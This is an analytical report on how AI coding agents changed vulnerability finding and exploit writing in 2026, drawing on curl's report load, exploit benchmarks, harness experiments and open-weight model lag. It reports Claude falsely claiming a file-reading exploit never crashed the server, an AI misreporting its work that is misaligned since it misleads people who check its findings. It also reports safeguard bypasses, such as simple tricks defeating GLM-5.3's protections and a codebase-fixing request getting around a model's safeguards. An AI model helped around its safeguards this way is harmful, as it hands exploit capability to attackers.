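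Ending the bounty may have driven away people who were only after the money, but that can't be the whole explanation, because maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they saw the same trend. Better models and agents that can run code are a more likely cause of such a widespread change. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg notes that reports now often come with a program that triggers the problem. Producing one used to be a complicated part of a reporter's work but now takes "just a prompt or two".

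The number of reports also rose. In September 2025, curl received three or four a week, according to Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). By mid-April 2026 it received one every 20 hours. At that rate, with 15.5 percent confirmed, a year would bring about 440 reports and 68 vulnerabilities. Stenberg forecast fewer vulnerabilities, close to 50, in April and raised his forecast to 55 in May. By 18 September curl had published 45 and had at least 20 more waiting, although it refused all reports in July.

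At a confirmation rate of 15 to 16 percent, the team examines six or seven reports for each vulnerability it confirms, about as many as in 2024. Finding a flaw in curl now takes far less effort, but confirming one may take the maintainers more time than before, since Stenberg writes in his slides that better reports take longer to assess.

### Real bugs with the wrong label

For curl, the main problem now is that models mistake ordinary bugs for vulnerabilities. Stenberg thinks they are still bad at telling the two apart, though he says the same of human reporters. The distinction depends on who uses the program and how. A flaw that makes curl give a confusing error message after an unlikely series of commands is an ordinary bug, but one that sends someone's password to the wrong server after the same commands is a vulnerability.

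Careful human involvement does not remove the problem. In June a security engineer at Trail of Bits spent a week examining curl, apparently with OpenAI's models. Stenberg's email of 12 June lists 22 resulting issues, one of which the team was treating as a confirmed vulnerability. Anthropic's scanner did a little better in November, with five vulnerabilities among its 45 claims. Of those claims, 41 were correct if any real bug counts, as it may have for Firefox. According to Stenberg, one of the other four had the issue backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described.

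Labelling an ordinary bug as a vulnerability creates extra work, even when the bug is real. curl's developers can fix an ordinary bug whenever they like. For a vulnerability, they also have to agree on a severity, work out which versions it affects, register a CVE, write an advisory and fix the older versions they still support. AISLE avoided creating this work in September, when it sent curl 160 findings marked as *not* vulnerabilities. Stenberg agreed that most were real bugs, and in an email of 25 September he described the team working through them in any order it liked, with no deadline.

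curl can't simply refuse to deal with trivial vulnerabilities either. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg explains that a reporter can appeal if a project does not register one, and somebody else may then register it.

Duplicates are a separate problem because they can be completely correct. If five people run similar models on the thumbnail program and all report the bad sum, precision is 100 percent, but four of the five reports are useless to the maintainer because they contain nothing new. Someone still has to read far enough into each report to notice that it describes the same flaw, and AI-written reports are long and vary in wording. Anthropic can divide up the work among its own agents, but people who don't know about each other can't coordinate in this way.

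### The people who do the checking

In September 2025, curl's security team had seven people, and assessing a report took anything from hours to several days and usually involved more than one of them. If each report takes six hours of work in total, three or four reports a week take about 21 hours, and one report every 20 hours adds up to about 50 hours of work a week. Over several days in October 2026, curl received about ten reports a day, according to Stenberg's email of 24 October. At that rate, a week's reports would take 420 hours, while seven people working full time have 280.

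Stenberg spent most of that week sorting reports. In September he had worked through the whole queue, confirmed thirteen vulnerabilities and written advisories for all of them. Then "the next wave hit", as he wrote in an email on 13 September. In May he had written that his wife was worried about his working hours (quoted in Willison, *26th May 2026*, 2026).

Since 26 October, curl has handled low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public so that outsiders can help assess them. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit them, and sees no way to avoid it. Over 90 percent of submissions in recent years were quickly recognisable as less than high severity.

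The month without reports suggests that most reports could wait. In his August review of the pause, Stenberg writes that no emergency came up, paying customers noticed no difference and the maintainers felt better within days. Nobody yet knows whether attackers took advantage, he writes, though he would be surprised if they had. But a project that paused reports for longer would eventually miss something serious. On 15 September, six weeks after curl reopened, Anthropic reported the high-severity flaw that Tong had found.

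Other projects have fewer people to do this work. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) summarises an article that six people wrote for the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists. They accept that AI contributions may get better as models improve, but point out that a person still has to assess the added volume. Their example of thin funding is the Apache Software Foundation, whose projects rely on volunteers and sponsorships and which took in about $2.4 million in 2024.

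Anthropic ran into the same limit before its reports reached the maintainers. It paid security contractors to validate every report by hand before sending it, and Carlini and colleagues say the length of this process is one reason so few of the flaws had patches. They wrote that Anthropic might eventually need to relax the human review. That would speed up Anthropic's reporting and leave more of the checking to the projects.

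Checking reports of memory errors takes little enough effort that it doesn't prevent a step change in discovery. Checking is still an obstacle for permissions and business logic, though a project can make it easier by writing down what its software should allow, so that an agent can test against it. Curl's experience suggests that agents cannot yet reliably decide which real bugs matter. Ptacek predicted that maintainers would receive a steady supply of verified, serious vulnerabilities. That looks right for Firefox, but the steady supply of reports curl receives, though mostly accurate, rarely describes serious vulnerabilities.

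Attackers can skip most of this work because they do not have to agree on a severity or write an advisory, and a working exploit proves to them that a flaw is real. The worse of the two checkers produced 116 reports, of which 18 were real vulnerabilities. A maintainer has to go through all 116 to fix all 18, while an attacker who needs only one can try reports at random and find a real one after about six, on average.

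## Turning bugs into working exploits, and the limits of current models

An attacker who identifies a real vulnerability still has to turn it into a working exploit. Many of the flaws that agents find first appear as crashes, and a crash alone doesn't let an attacker read files or take over a machine.

### From a crash to control

If a stranger uploads a picture that triggers the arithmetic error in the thumbnail program, the program may simply crash, and the photo company has no thumbnails until somebody restarts it.

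To take over the server, the attacker has to turn the random damage to the program's memory into a change of their choosing. They usually have to learn where things are in memory too, because modern systems shuffle the layout each time a program starts. Then they have to make the program run their instructions instead of its own. Even then, they have only the thumbnail program's permissions, and a careful company runs it in a sandbox, away from the customer database.

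A browser adds more layers of defense. Chrome runs the code on web pages in an engine called V8, which has an inner sandbox around the memory a page's code can access. An attacker who escapes that sandbox and takes over the engine controls roughly one tab. An outer sandbox separates the tab from the rest of the computer, and the operating system's own permissions are a further barrier. A test described as run "with the sandbox on" may include only the inner sandbox.

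Small improvements multiply across these stages, as they do for flaws that take several insights to find. A model with a 50 percent chance of passing each of four independent stages passes all four about 6 percent of the time. At 90 percent per stage, it passes all four 66 percent of the time.

Layers of defence also help only where they cover the faulty code. Mythos Preview found and exploited a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system used on many servers. The flaw let anyone on the internet who could reach a machine's file-sharing service take complete control of the machine. Carlini and colleagues write that they might have dismissed the flaw after reading the code, because a standard defence should have stopped the attack. They learned that the defence did not cover that code only because the model tried the attack.

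### Anthropic's own trials

Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits for flaws in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine and gained partial control in 29 more attempts. Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Mozilla fixed all the flaws in the next version of Firefox.

The target was only a test program that imitated one Firefox process, and it had no outer sandbox. The 181 figure counts successful attempts, so many of the exploits may use the same few flaws. The trials are strong evidence that Mythos Preview was far better than Opus 4.6 at the early stages of an exploit, but they provide no evidence about the later stages.

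In Anthropic's test of about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects, the models also differed most at the highest severity levels. The test graded crashes from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each reached tier 3 once, their highest result. Mythos Preview caused a handful of crashes at tiers 3 and 4 and reached tier 5 on ten fully patched programs. That is only one entry point in 700, but the model had a single try at each, and OSS-Fuzz had already been testing the projects.

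Anthropic also tested Mythos Preview on n-days, which are publicly known vulnerabilities. Given a list of 100 Linux kernel flaws from 2024 and 2025, the model picked 40 that looked exploitable. It then tried to write an exploit for each that would give an ordinary user full control of the machine, and more than half of these attempts worked. One of the harder exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000, whereas Carlini and colleagues say such work has historically taken a skilled researcher days to weeks.

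This test has weaknesses too. The flaws were public, and in a few cases the model referred to published exploit write-ups. The two exploits that Anthropic describes in detail also need a permission that most well-secured machines switch off. But the model built nearly a dozen similar exploits from previously unknown flaws in Linux, with all defences on, so memorization can't explain the whole result.

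### ExploitBench

Outside researchers published two harder tests in May 2026. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) graded how far each model got through 16 stages on 41 known V8 flaws, from running the faulty code to running code of its own choosing. V8's inner sandbox and other defences were on, as in the version people use. Each model received the patch for the flaw and had three tries of up to 300 turns, where a turn is one round of thinking and one action.

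Grading software checked every stage, and an attempt earned credit only if it worked three times in a row while the software changed the memory layout. The models submitted 429 attempts with hardcoded memory addresses, which would fail on another machine, and none of these earned credit.

The table shows how many of the 41 flaws each model took to each stage in at least one of its three tries.

| Stage | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 |
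|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| Gained some control inside the inner sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| Got outside the inner sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Redirected the program | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Ran its own code | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations, triggered about 1.4 times as many flaws as GPT-5.5, the best model then on general sale. It gained some control over 2.7 times as many and escaped the inner sandbox on ten times as many. Comparing the models on crashes alone would therefore understate the difference that matters to an attacker.

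GPT-5.5 did exploit one flaw to run its own code when Lee and Brumley used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, instead of their own harness. The benchmark's website later credited it with two, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*. Mythos Preview's total reached 21 flaws when Cheng and colleagues added a second set of runs, in which the harness gave the model occasional reminders.

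More turns would probably not have closed the gap, because the public models often stopped well short of the 300-turn limit. Lee and Brumley conclude that these models lacked the reasoning ability for the next stage.

The gap was smaller on a target without these layers. Cheng and colleagues tested models on twelve smart contracts, which are programs that hold money on a blockchain. Attacks on all twelve were reported after the models' training data ended. Mythos Preview exploited every contract and took $35 million in simulation, while the next-best model took about $20 million. These totals are a rough measure of skill because a few contracts that hold a lot of money can account for most of the amount taken.

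Success on ExploitBench means taking control of the engine, but an attacker would still have to escape the outer sandbox. Lee and Brumley also left out the work of making an exploit useful to a criminal, who has to avoid security software, keep access after the first break-in and deal with uncertainty about exactly which version the victim runs.

### ExploitGym

The other test, *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), came from a team led by researchers at Berkeley, including some who had built CyberGym. It contains 898 known flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent gets a description and an input that triggers the flaw, but not the patch. It has one two-hour attempt to steal a secret that it can reach only by running code with privileges it should not have. A second agent then checks whether the first used the intended flaw.

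The main results come from tests on software with several standard defences switched off. Wang and colleagues then turned the defences on and reran only the tasks that a model had already solved.

| Model | Exploited with defences off | Of these, also with defences on |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 |
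| Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 |

The defences stopped 71 percent of Mythos Preview's exploits and 82 percent of GPT-5.5's. They stopped every exploit from four of the other five models. This supports Ptacek's friend at the large software company, who expected layers of defence to keep exploits difficult. But an attacker may need only one exploit, and 45 got through.

The gap between Mythos Preview, the restricted model, and GPT-5.5, the best public one, looks much smaller in ExploitGym than in ExploitBench. GPT-5.5 did better on the Linux kernel, with 22 exploits to Mythos Preview's 12. With defences on, eight of GPT-5.5's exploits still worked, compared with three of Mythos Preview's. Agents also stole the secret through flaws they had not been given. Including those cases, the totals are 226 for Mythos Preview and 210 for GPT-5.5. The models may have already known about some of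 these extra flaws in old software, but in a few runs the agent decided that its assigned flaw was useless and looked for another.

The two benchmarks agree more closely on V8, where 17 of Mythos Preview's exploits and three of GPT-5.5's worked despite the defences. Much of the disagreement between the benchmarks therefore comes from how many layers of defence an exploit had to get past.

A model can also score low because it gives up early. Opus 4.7 was newer than Opus 4.6 but solved fewer tasks, often because it quickly labelled a flaw impossible to exploit. When Wang and colleagues allowed six hours per task, Opus 4.6 solved almost no new tasks after the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still solving new ones well past two hours. Mythos Preview's score of 157 therefore depends partly on the time limit.

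Anthropic ran its own models on both benchmarks, and the ExploitGym team included people from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, although the academics designed the test. Lee and Brumley checked Anthropic's transcripts. Epoch AI's finding of a jump in exploit development is partly based on the same two benchmarks, which are included in its combined index of hacking tests.

### The models of autumn 2026

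The May scores are already out of date. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gave these results for newer models:

| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym | 20 newer V8 flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 42.4% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 30.3% | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 30.4% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 28.4% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 22.0% | – |

OpenAI ran its own models without their usual safeguards, and the Fable scores come from Mythos, the version of the same model with fewer safeguards.

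OpenAI does not explain what an ExploitBench percentage measures. It could be the share of flaws on which the model ran its own code, or the average share of the 16 stages it reached. In May, Mythos Preview scored 44 percent on the first measure and about 60 percent on the second, based on the average that The Decoder reports. GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 scored higher under either measure. Within about four months, models that Anthropic and OpenAI sold to the public had overtaken, on this benchmark, the model Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release.

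Mythos Preview scored 17.5 percent on ExploitGym, with 157 exploits. Astra scored 42.4 percent, which would be about 380 exploits, more than the 239 that all the May models produced between them. The comparison is approximate because OpenAI removed the time limit, though OpenAI says this made little difference because its models are fast.

The last column is probably the best guide to what these models can do with a new flaw. OpenAI worried that the older flaws, or write-ups of them, were in the training data, so it built a new test using 20 serious V8 flaws from June to August 2026. Astra's score fell from 100 to 39 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol's fell to 5.5 percent, or 11.5 percent when it ran into fewer limits. Memorization may explain part of the drop, but the new test is also harder, because the exploit has to work in official Chrome releases, and some of the flaws may not be exploitable.

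Even so, 39 percent is a high rate for flaws in one of the world's best-defended programs, all disclosed within the previous three months. Astra also found and used two zero-days during the test.

Ptacek had also predicted full chains of exploits against hardened targets. In April, Carlini and colleagues described a web page that would let an attacker write to the core of a visitor's operating system. Mythos Preview had found and exploited the first flaws alone, but people worked with it on the rest. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes expert-led tests in which Astra built a complete chain that escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. Astra also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user administrator rights. OpenAI names neither product, so outsiders cannot judge how hard these targets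 were. But if OpenAI's account is broadly right, Ptacek's prediction came true within six months.

In 2026, companies' restrictions on their models increasingly kept most people from getting a working browser exploit, and the models' lack of skill was less often the obstacle. The version of Astra that OpenAI launched refuses to write even a proof of concept, and in May OpenAI's default safeguards blocked every exploit GPT-5.5 attempted in ExploitGym.

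### What agents still miss

A flaw is useful only if some input gets the program to the faulty line in the right state. *SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this step on its own. Agents received the source code of a real program and one branch, a place where the program does one thing if a condition holds and another if it doesn't. They had to write an input that sent the program down the chosen path. The 60 tasks came from 16 programs, and a fuzzer had already shown that every chosen branch was reachable.

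The best agent succeeded on only 55 percent of the tasks, even with a tool that told it how close it was getting. Across seven models, agents with the tool reached the right function 75 percent of the time but met the condition in only about half of those cases. In the thumbnail program, an agent that failed this way would get a picture as far as the code for the rare format but not work out which dimensions make the sum go wrong.

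For Ptacek's second premise, this suggests that meeting a flaw's conditions is the harder part of the search. Without the tool, the average success rate dropped from 36 to 19 percent. This fits Payer's view that agents are better than chatbots mainly because they can test their guesses.

The study is weak evidence about the strongest models, though, because Shi and colleagues tested only Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi models, all from Chinese developers. GLM-5.1, one of the seven models tested, exploited four flaws in ExploitGym, while Mythos Preview exploited 157. The study is more useful as a guide to what someone could do with a cheaper model. Five of the models also spent 12 hours on each of 11 programs that a fuzzer had already tested for three days, and together they found 13 real bugs.

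Mythos Preview failed to attack the Linux kernel from another machine. It also found a flaw in the software that cloud companies use to keep customers' virtual machines apart, but could not build a working exploit for it. Those results date from April, and stronger models may have got further since.

### Does secret source code protect?

Companies such as Microsoft and Apple keep much of their source code private and distribute compiled programs, which processors can run but people can't easily read. Turning a compiled program back into something readable is slow, specialised work. Ptacek predicted that keeping source code private would soon offer little protection.

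Mythos Preview searched closed-source software by first reconstructing the code. Carlini and colleagues report flaws that could be used to shut down servers remotely, flaws in phone firmware that gave them full control of the device, and chains of flaws that gave an ordinary user full control of a desktop computer.

Later models are much better at the first step. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out a compiled program's core logic, OpenAI reports that Astra solved 88 percent of tasks at the first attempt and 99 percent within four. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 56 percent at the first attempt, and Opus 5 solved 12.5 percent. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model reverse-engineered components of an up-to-date phone and found that an app with permission to read text messages could also change or delete them. A fuzzer would probably have missed this flaw because it breaks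 a permission rule without causing a crash.

This evidence shows that keeping source code secret no longer stops a strong model from finding flaws, but not how much harder it makes the search. One way to measure that would be to give agents the same programs with and without source code and compare the flaws they find per dollar. Nobody has published such a comparison yet.

Keeping source code secret still helps when attackers can't get the compiled program either. Anyone can download a browser or buy a printer and copy the software inside it. But the photo company's website runs only on the company's server, so an attacker has to probe it from outside, and the company may notice.

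### Do models only recombine what people know?

In the spring, Mozilla had seen nothing from Mythos Preview that an elite human could not have found, and Stenberg had seen no new kind of vulnerability. Carlini and colleagues said the model's exploits used well-known techniques, even where the flaws and the way the model combined them were new. They added that most human researchers also reuse known techniques.

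The best evidence of more than gradual improvement comes from ExploitBench. The publicly known exploits for one V8 flaw worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Cheng and colleagues quote Lee, who had once discussed the same plan with the original exploit's author, "which we quickly dismissed due to the complexity of the approach". He knew of no public information about the technique. Bugcrowd, where Brumley also works, adds that for another flaw, the model wrote the first exploit that works on the type of processor found in most PCs and servers.

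The agent apparently reinvented an unwritten technique that two people had already thought of, and carried it out although the experts had thought it too complicated to try. This bears directly on the doubt Ptacek took most seriously, about techniques that nobody has written down. It is a single case, and Lee cannot rule out that something similar was in the training data.

OpenAI rated Astra's hacking ability "Critical", the top level in its safety framework. A model can reach that level either by developing zero-day exploits for many hardened systems or by devising new strategies for whole attacks. OpenAI's description of Astra fits the first condition, which requires no new technique, so the rating does not establish whether coding agents bring a step change or gradual improvement to vulnerability research.

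On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so even software that implements it correctly is affected. The flaws that Mythos Preview found in cryptography software in April were programmers' errors in implementing sound mathematics.

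The December discoveries are strong evidence that models can do more than rearrange what people have published, though outsiders can't tell how original the reasoning was because the companies are withholding their methods. They are much weaker evidence that models can be original in writing exploits, because proving something about a cipher and getting past a browser's defences take different skills, and a model could be inventive at one but not the other. More direct evidence would be a model finding a new class of bug or a new, general way around a defence.

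## How much is due to the model, the tools and the money

When Anthropic launched Mythos Preview in April 2026, selected organisations got a stronger model, money to run it and a good reason to search their own code, all at the same time. If the model was the main cause of the change, Ptacek was right to base his forecast on "frontier models", and companies can slow the change by restricting access to them. If tools and money matter as much, people with an ordinary model, a good harness and a budget could already have done much of the same work.

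### What one prompt can do

The best evidence for crediting the model is that it needs little help. Carlini's 500 flaws came from running a short prompt in a loop. In April, one prompt to Claude led in 101 minutes to a working exploit for a widely used version of the mail server qmail, according to Calif, a security firm that has worked with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

The security company Forescout ran a more controlled test. It gave eight models the same prompt and the same old version of OpenNDS, which runs the login page on many Wi-Fi networks. Forescout's researchers already knew of serious flaws in this version and had removed some of the easier ones. Each model had five runs to find a flaw that would let an attacker run code.

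Opus 4.6 succeeded in three of five runs, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek v3.2 succeeded in one each, and the other five models never did. The flaws Opus found included one that Forescout's researchers had missed when they analysed the code by hand. Since the prompt and target were the same, the differences must come from the models or from luck. Luck could matter a lot with only five runs per model, because a model that succeeds a third of the time will fail all five about 13 percent of the time.

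Forescout then tried RAPTOR, a specialised framework that combines Claude agents with conventional code scanners, on the latest version of OpenNDS. It raised 72 alerts and dismissed 66 of them itself. Another agent, which could test the alerts on a running copy, dismissed four more, and the remaining two were real, new flaws. But RAPTOR missed the flaw that Opus had found with only a prompt, even though it was still in the code. The scanners could not follow data from one programming language into another, and the agents examined only the code that the scanners had flagged. Forescout later added rules and better prompts to a similar workflow and found a fourth flaw, which also crossed between languages.

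Forescout's comparison with the previous year is harder to interpret. In 2025, 55 percent of the 50 models it tested failed at basic vulnerability research and 93 percent failed at writing exploits. In 2026, all eight models passed the basic tests, and half wrote a working exploit in the easier of two exercises. The models had improved, but they also now worked as agents that ran commands themselves, whereas a researcher had carried out their instructions by hand in 2025. Forescout had also chosen most of the eight because they or their predecessors had done well before.

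### What a harness adds

The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found was in code that Niels Provos added in 1998. In an August 2026 article for APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, Provos argues that such discoveries depend on the harness and do not need a restricted model.

In his harness, a coordinating agent reads a journal of the work so far, rather than the code, and decides which specialist agent to send next. The model has no memory between runs, so each agent catches up by reading the journal. The agents test a suspected vulnerability on a single function first, then on several components together, and on the whole program only if necessary.

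The OpenBSD replication is fairly weak evidence. Provos pointed the agents at code he knew was faulty. Sonnet 4.6 identified the flaw but did not demonstrate it, and he had to guide Opus 4.6 manually until it crashed a running copy of OpenBSD.

His new discoveries are more convincing. After he improved the harness, it found previously unknown bugs, some of them vulnerabilities, in four widely used open-source projects. In one project, the open-weight model GLM 5.1 found an 18-year-old flaw and wrote a demonstration without his help, though he then worked with Opus 4.7 to establish how serious it was. He has not named the projects because their developers are still fixing the flaws.

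An investigation took about 10 million tokens and cost $150 with Opus or $30 with Sonnet. GLM 5.1, a weaker model, needed 27 million tokens on average but cost about the same as Sonnet because each token was cheaper. Extra work can make up for a weaker model only up to a point, since a smaller model that Provos tried could not run the workflow at all. He concludes that model quality "sets the floor", but that cheap models are now good enough.

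His experiments show that old, serious flaws can be found without Mythos Preview. He did not run the same models on the same projects without his harness, so the experiments do not show whether the harness was necessary.

The harness can also account for nearly all of a system's success. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) built a swarm of agents on a model with 1.2 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. They planted nine flaws in a program of about 550 lines, and the full system found all nine. When they removed the search patterns and test inputs that people had written, the model identified the right line for two of the flaws and could not trigger any of them.

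The perfect score is weak evidence of how the system would perform on other software, as Riegler and colleagues acknowledge, because they developed it over five versions against the same nine flaws. One early version scored 100 percent because it read the answers in the program's comments. They also did not test a larger model. But the experiment shows how easily people could credit a model with work that ordinary pattern matching and fuzzing did.

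Riegler and colleagues also describe a more impressive result from AgentFlow, a system that automatically redesigns its own harness. Using an open-weight model, it found ten unknown flaws in a widely used browser, all confirmed by the browser's maker. Two were critical sandbox escapes. The search ran on 192 processors for a week, or about 32,000 processor-hours, so the result is evidence that money matters as well as tools.

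The US government faced the same question in June, when it suspended foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for about three weeks. According to Anthropic, the government did so because someone had got around a model's safeguards by asking it to read a code base and fix the flaws. Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same flaws, which would mean that the result did not depend on the two restricted models.

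### Small models and isolated code

AISLE played down the model's importance the most, based on a test of small models that many sceptics cited in April. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes giving eight models the faulty function behind the 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found, telling them that the function handled data from the network, and asking them to assess its security. All eight found the flaw in a single answer, without tools. The smallest used 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens.

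The OpenBSD flaw was harder. One small model produced a full explanation, another produced a mostly complete one, and a third classified the code as secure, although it had done well on FreeBSD. Fort calls this pattern "jagged" and argues that expertise built into the surrounding system matters more than the model. He thinks running many cheap models on all the code will find more flaws than running one brilliant model on parts chosen by guesswork.

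The test's main weakness is that somebody had already found the right function. In the discussion of *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, one reader compared the task to telling a needle "from a single straw" when the real problem is finding it in a haystack. Fort wrote in his original post that he had not tested searches of whole projects, but many people who repeated his result left that out.

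A good harness could in principle split a project into functions and show each one to a cheap model, but many of the resulting alarms could be false. Fort later gave six of the models the repaired FreeBSD function as well, three times each. They flagged the faulty version in all 18 runs and the repaired version in 12 of 18. At those rates, 1,000 functions, of which 20 were vulnerable, would produce about 670 alarms, about 650 of them false. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, since a repaired function still looks a lot like a vulnerable one. Even so, checking the alarms would require an agent that can run the program.

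Fort replies to his critics that AISLE's commercial system does search whole projects. His *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* reports that the system found three more vulnerabilities in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished its own scan. However, according to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026), the system combines proprietary models with open ones that AISLE has trained further. Its success is good evidence that expertise and tools matter, but it does not show that small models are enough. It also doesn't show that AISLE's system is better than Mythos Preview, because a second search of a large project will usually find something the first one missed.

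### A hundred million dollars of searching

Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview and offered up to $100 million in credits. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security groups. At $20 a run, the full amount of credits would pay for five million runs, or 5,000 searches the size of the OpenBSD search. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities by September.

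Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity CVEs in the public catalogue from 21 organisations that had used Mythos Preview. The count was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. Epoch AI expected both figures to grow because vulnerabilities can take a while to reach the catalogue.

More searching alone can produce an increase of this size, so the rise does not show that the model was the cause. In the invented program with 100 bugs, a thousand runs of the same model found 2.5 times as many bugs as a hundred runs. Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for defenders, also added more searching. Some of the April entries may come from earlier models, since a CVE often appears only after developers have fixed the flaw.

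All 21 organisations had used Mythos Preview, so Epoch AI could compare them only with their own past. Comparing them with similar organisations that had received the same credits for Opus 4.6 would have shown roughly what the new model added.

The participants' own accounts do not show how much is due to the model either. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had done a year's worth of penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) in under three weeks. Amazon's cloud division found Mythos Preview better than earlier models. Neither statement, as Epoch AI reports it, includes how much an older model would have found for the same money.

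### What people still did

Calif has published some of the most useful accounts of how much people contribute, because its researchers describe what went wrong. *Claude + Humans vs nginx* (Cherni and Duong, 2026) describes how three people worked with Claude on a flaw it had found in nginx, a popular web server. Claude correctly identified the flaw and produced a crash, then built an exploit that could write files to the server. This was the most powerful result available, but the exploit worked only under settings that few real servers use.

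The researchers suggested a less ambitious exploit that would only read files, which required fewer unusual settings. Two of them tried this with Claude in separate sessions. In one, Claude replied that it was impossible, but in the other it produced a working exploit on the first try. The researchers later questioned one of the first exploit's awkward requirements and found a way to do without it. They also caught Claude's false claim that the file-reading exploit never crashed the server. Cherni and Duong say that Claude could test ideas faster than they could, but that they came up with the two ideas that made the flaw dangerous in practice.

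In a reply to a reader, Calif described its workflow as asking Claude to audit nginx, verifying the bugs, and looking up how many internet servers use the vulnerable settings. Claude's independent contribution was the audit, and the other two steps determined whether its findings had any value.

Calif's *An AI audit of FreeBSD*, from May, describes a similar division of labour. FreeBSD's developers told Calif what to focus on, the AI searched for flaws and wrote the exploits, and Calif's staff checked that the exploits worked and reported only the flaws they considered serious. They reported 15 bugs in the kernel. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied the tokens, so we can learn little from the project about what a paying customer would get.

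By August, people were doing less of the technical work. In *The WordPress Chain Massacre*, Ryan A. (2026) describes building a chain of exploits that turned a limited foothold on a web server into complete control of it. He did it in under an hour with OpenAI's Codex, and says a skilled operator would have needed a few weeks. The chain relied on known flaws. He writes that the key skill is now "knowing what is possible", and worries about how newcomers will acquire it if they never do the work by hand.

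Calif publishes its successes, so its accounts do not show how often the same approach fails. They suggest that in spring 2026, an expert with an agent could achieve much more than a beginner with the same agent. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* reports that Carlini had hundreds more possible Linux bugs that a person still needed to sort through.

### How far behind open-weight models are

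If only a few companies had capable models, they could decide who used them. Ptacek expected that control to last about nine months, until Chinese open-weight models had the same abilities.

AISI and Epoch AI have both measured how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier on cyber tasks. AISI published estimates in July, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and in December, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Barry's October analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch's combined index of hacking tests.

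| Open-weight model | Performed about as well as | Delay | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months | AISI, short tasks |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | just under 7 months | AISI, attacks on simulated networks |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | The best closed models of 6–7 months earlier | 6–7 months | Barry, combined index |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026, weights in November) | Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 4–5 months | AISI, newer simulated networks |

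Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a delay of six to ten months. In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI, the US government's testing centre, reached the same conclusion that AISI drew from its short tasks. The assessment also compares the model's hacking ability to that of Opus 4.6.

Ptacek's guess of nine months was therefore cautious. By the end of 2026 an open-weight model performed as well as Mythos 5, which is stronger than any model he could have used when he wrote his essay in March. Open-weight models are still behind because closed models have kept improving, but the closed models ahead of them did not exist when he made his forecast.

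People disagree about how good the Chinese model GLM-5.3 is. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, treat its release as the arrival of models as capable as Mythos Preview. If Barry's lag of six to seven months is counted back from that release in August, GLM-5.3's overall level is that of January or February, before Mythos Preview came out. Both could be right, since a model can build complete exploits and still do worse on average across many tests. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the comparison. Fasano and colleagues found that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time and never worked on Claude models with safeguards.

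GLM-5.3 is good enough to do damage, whatever its exact rank. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, had it study security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. It produced working attacks on six recent releases, at a computing cost of about $1,000 per release. A user could have lost files and saved passwords just by loading a malicious page.

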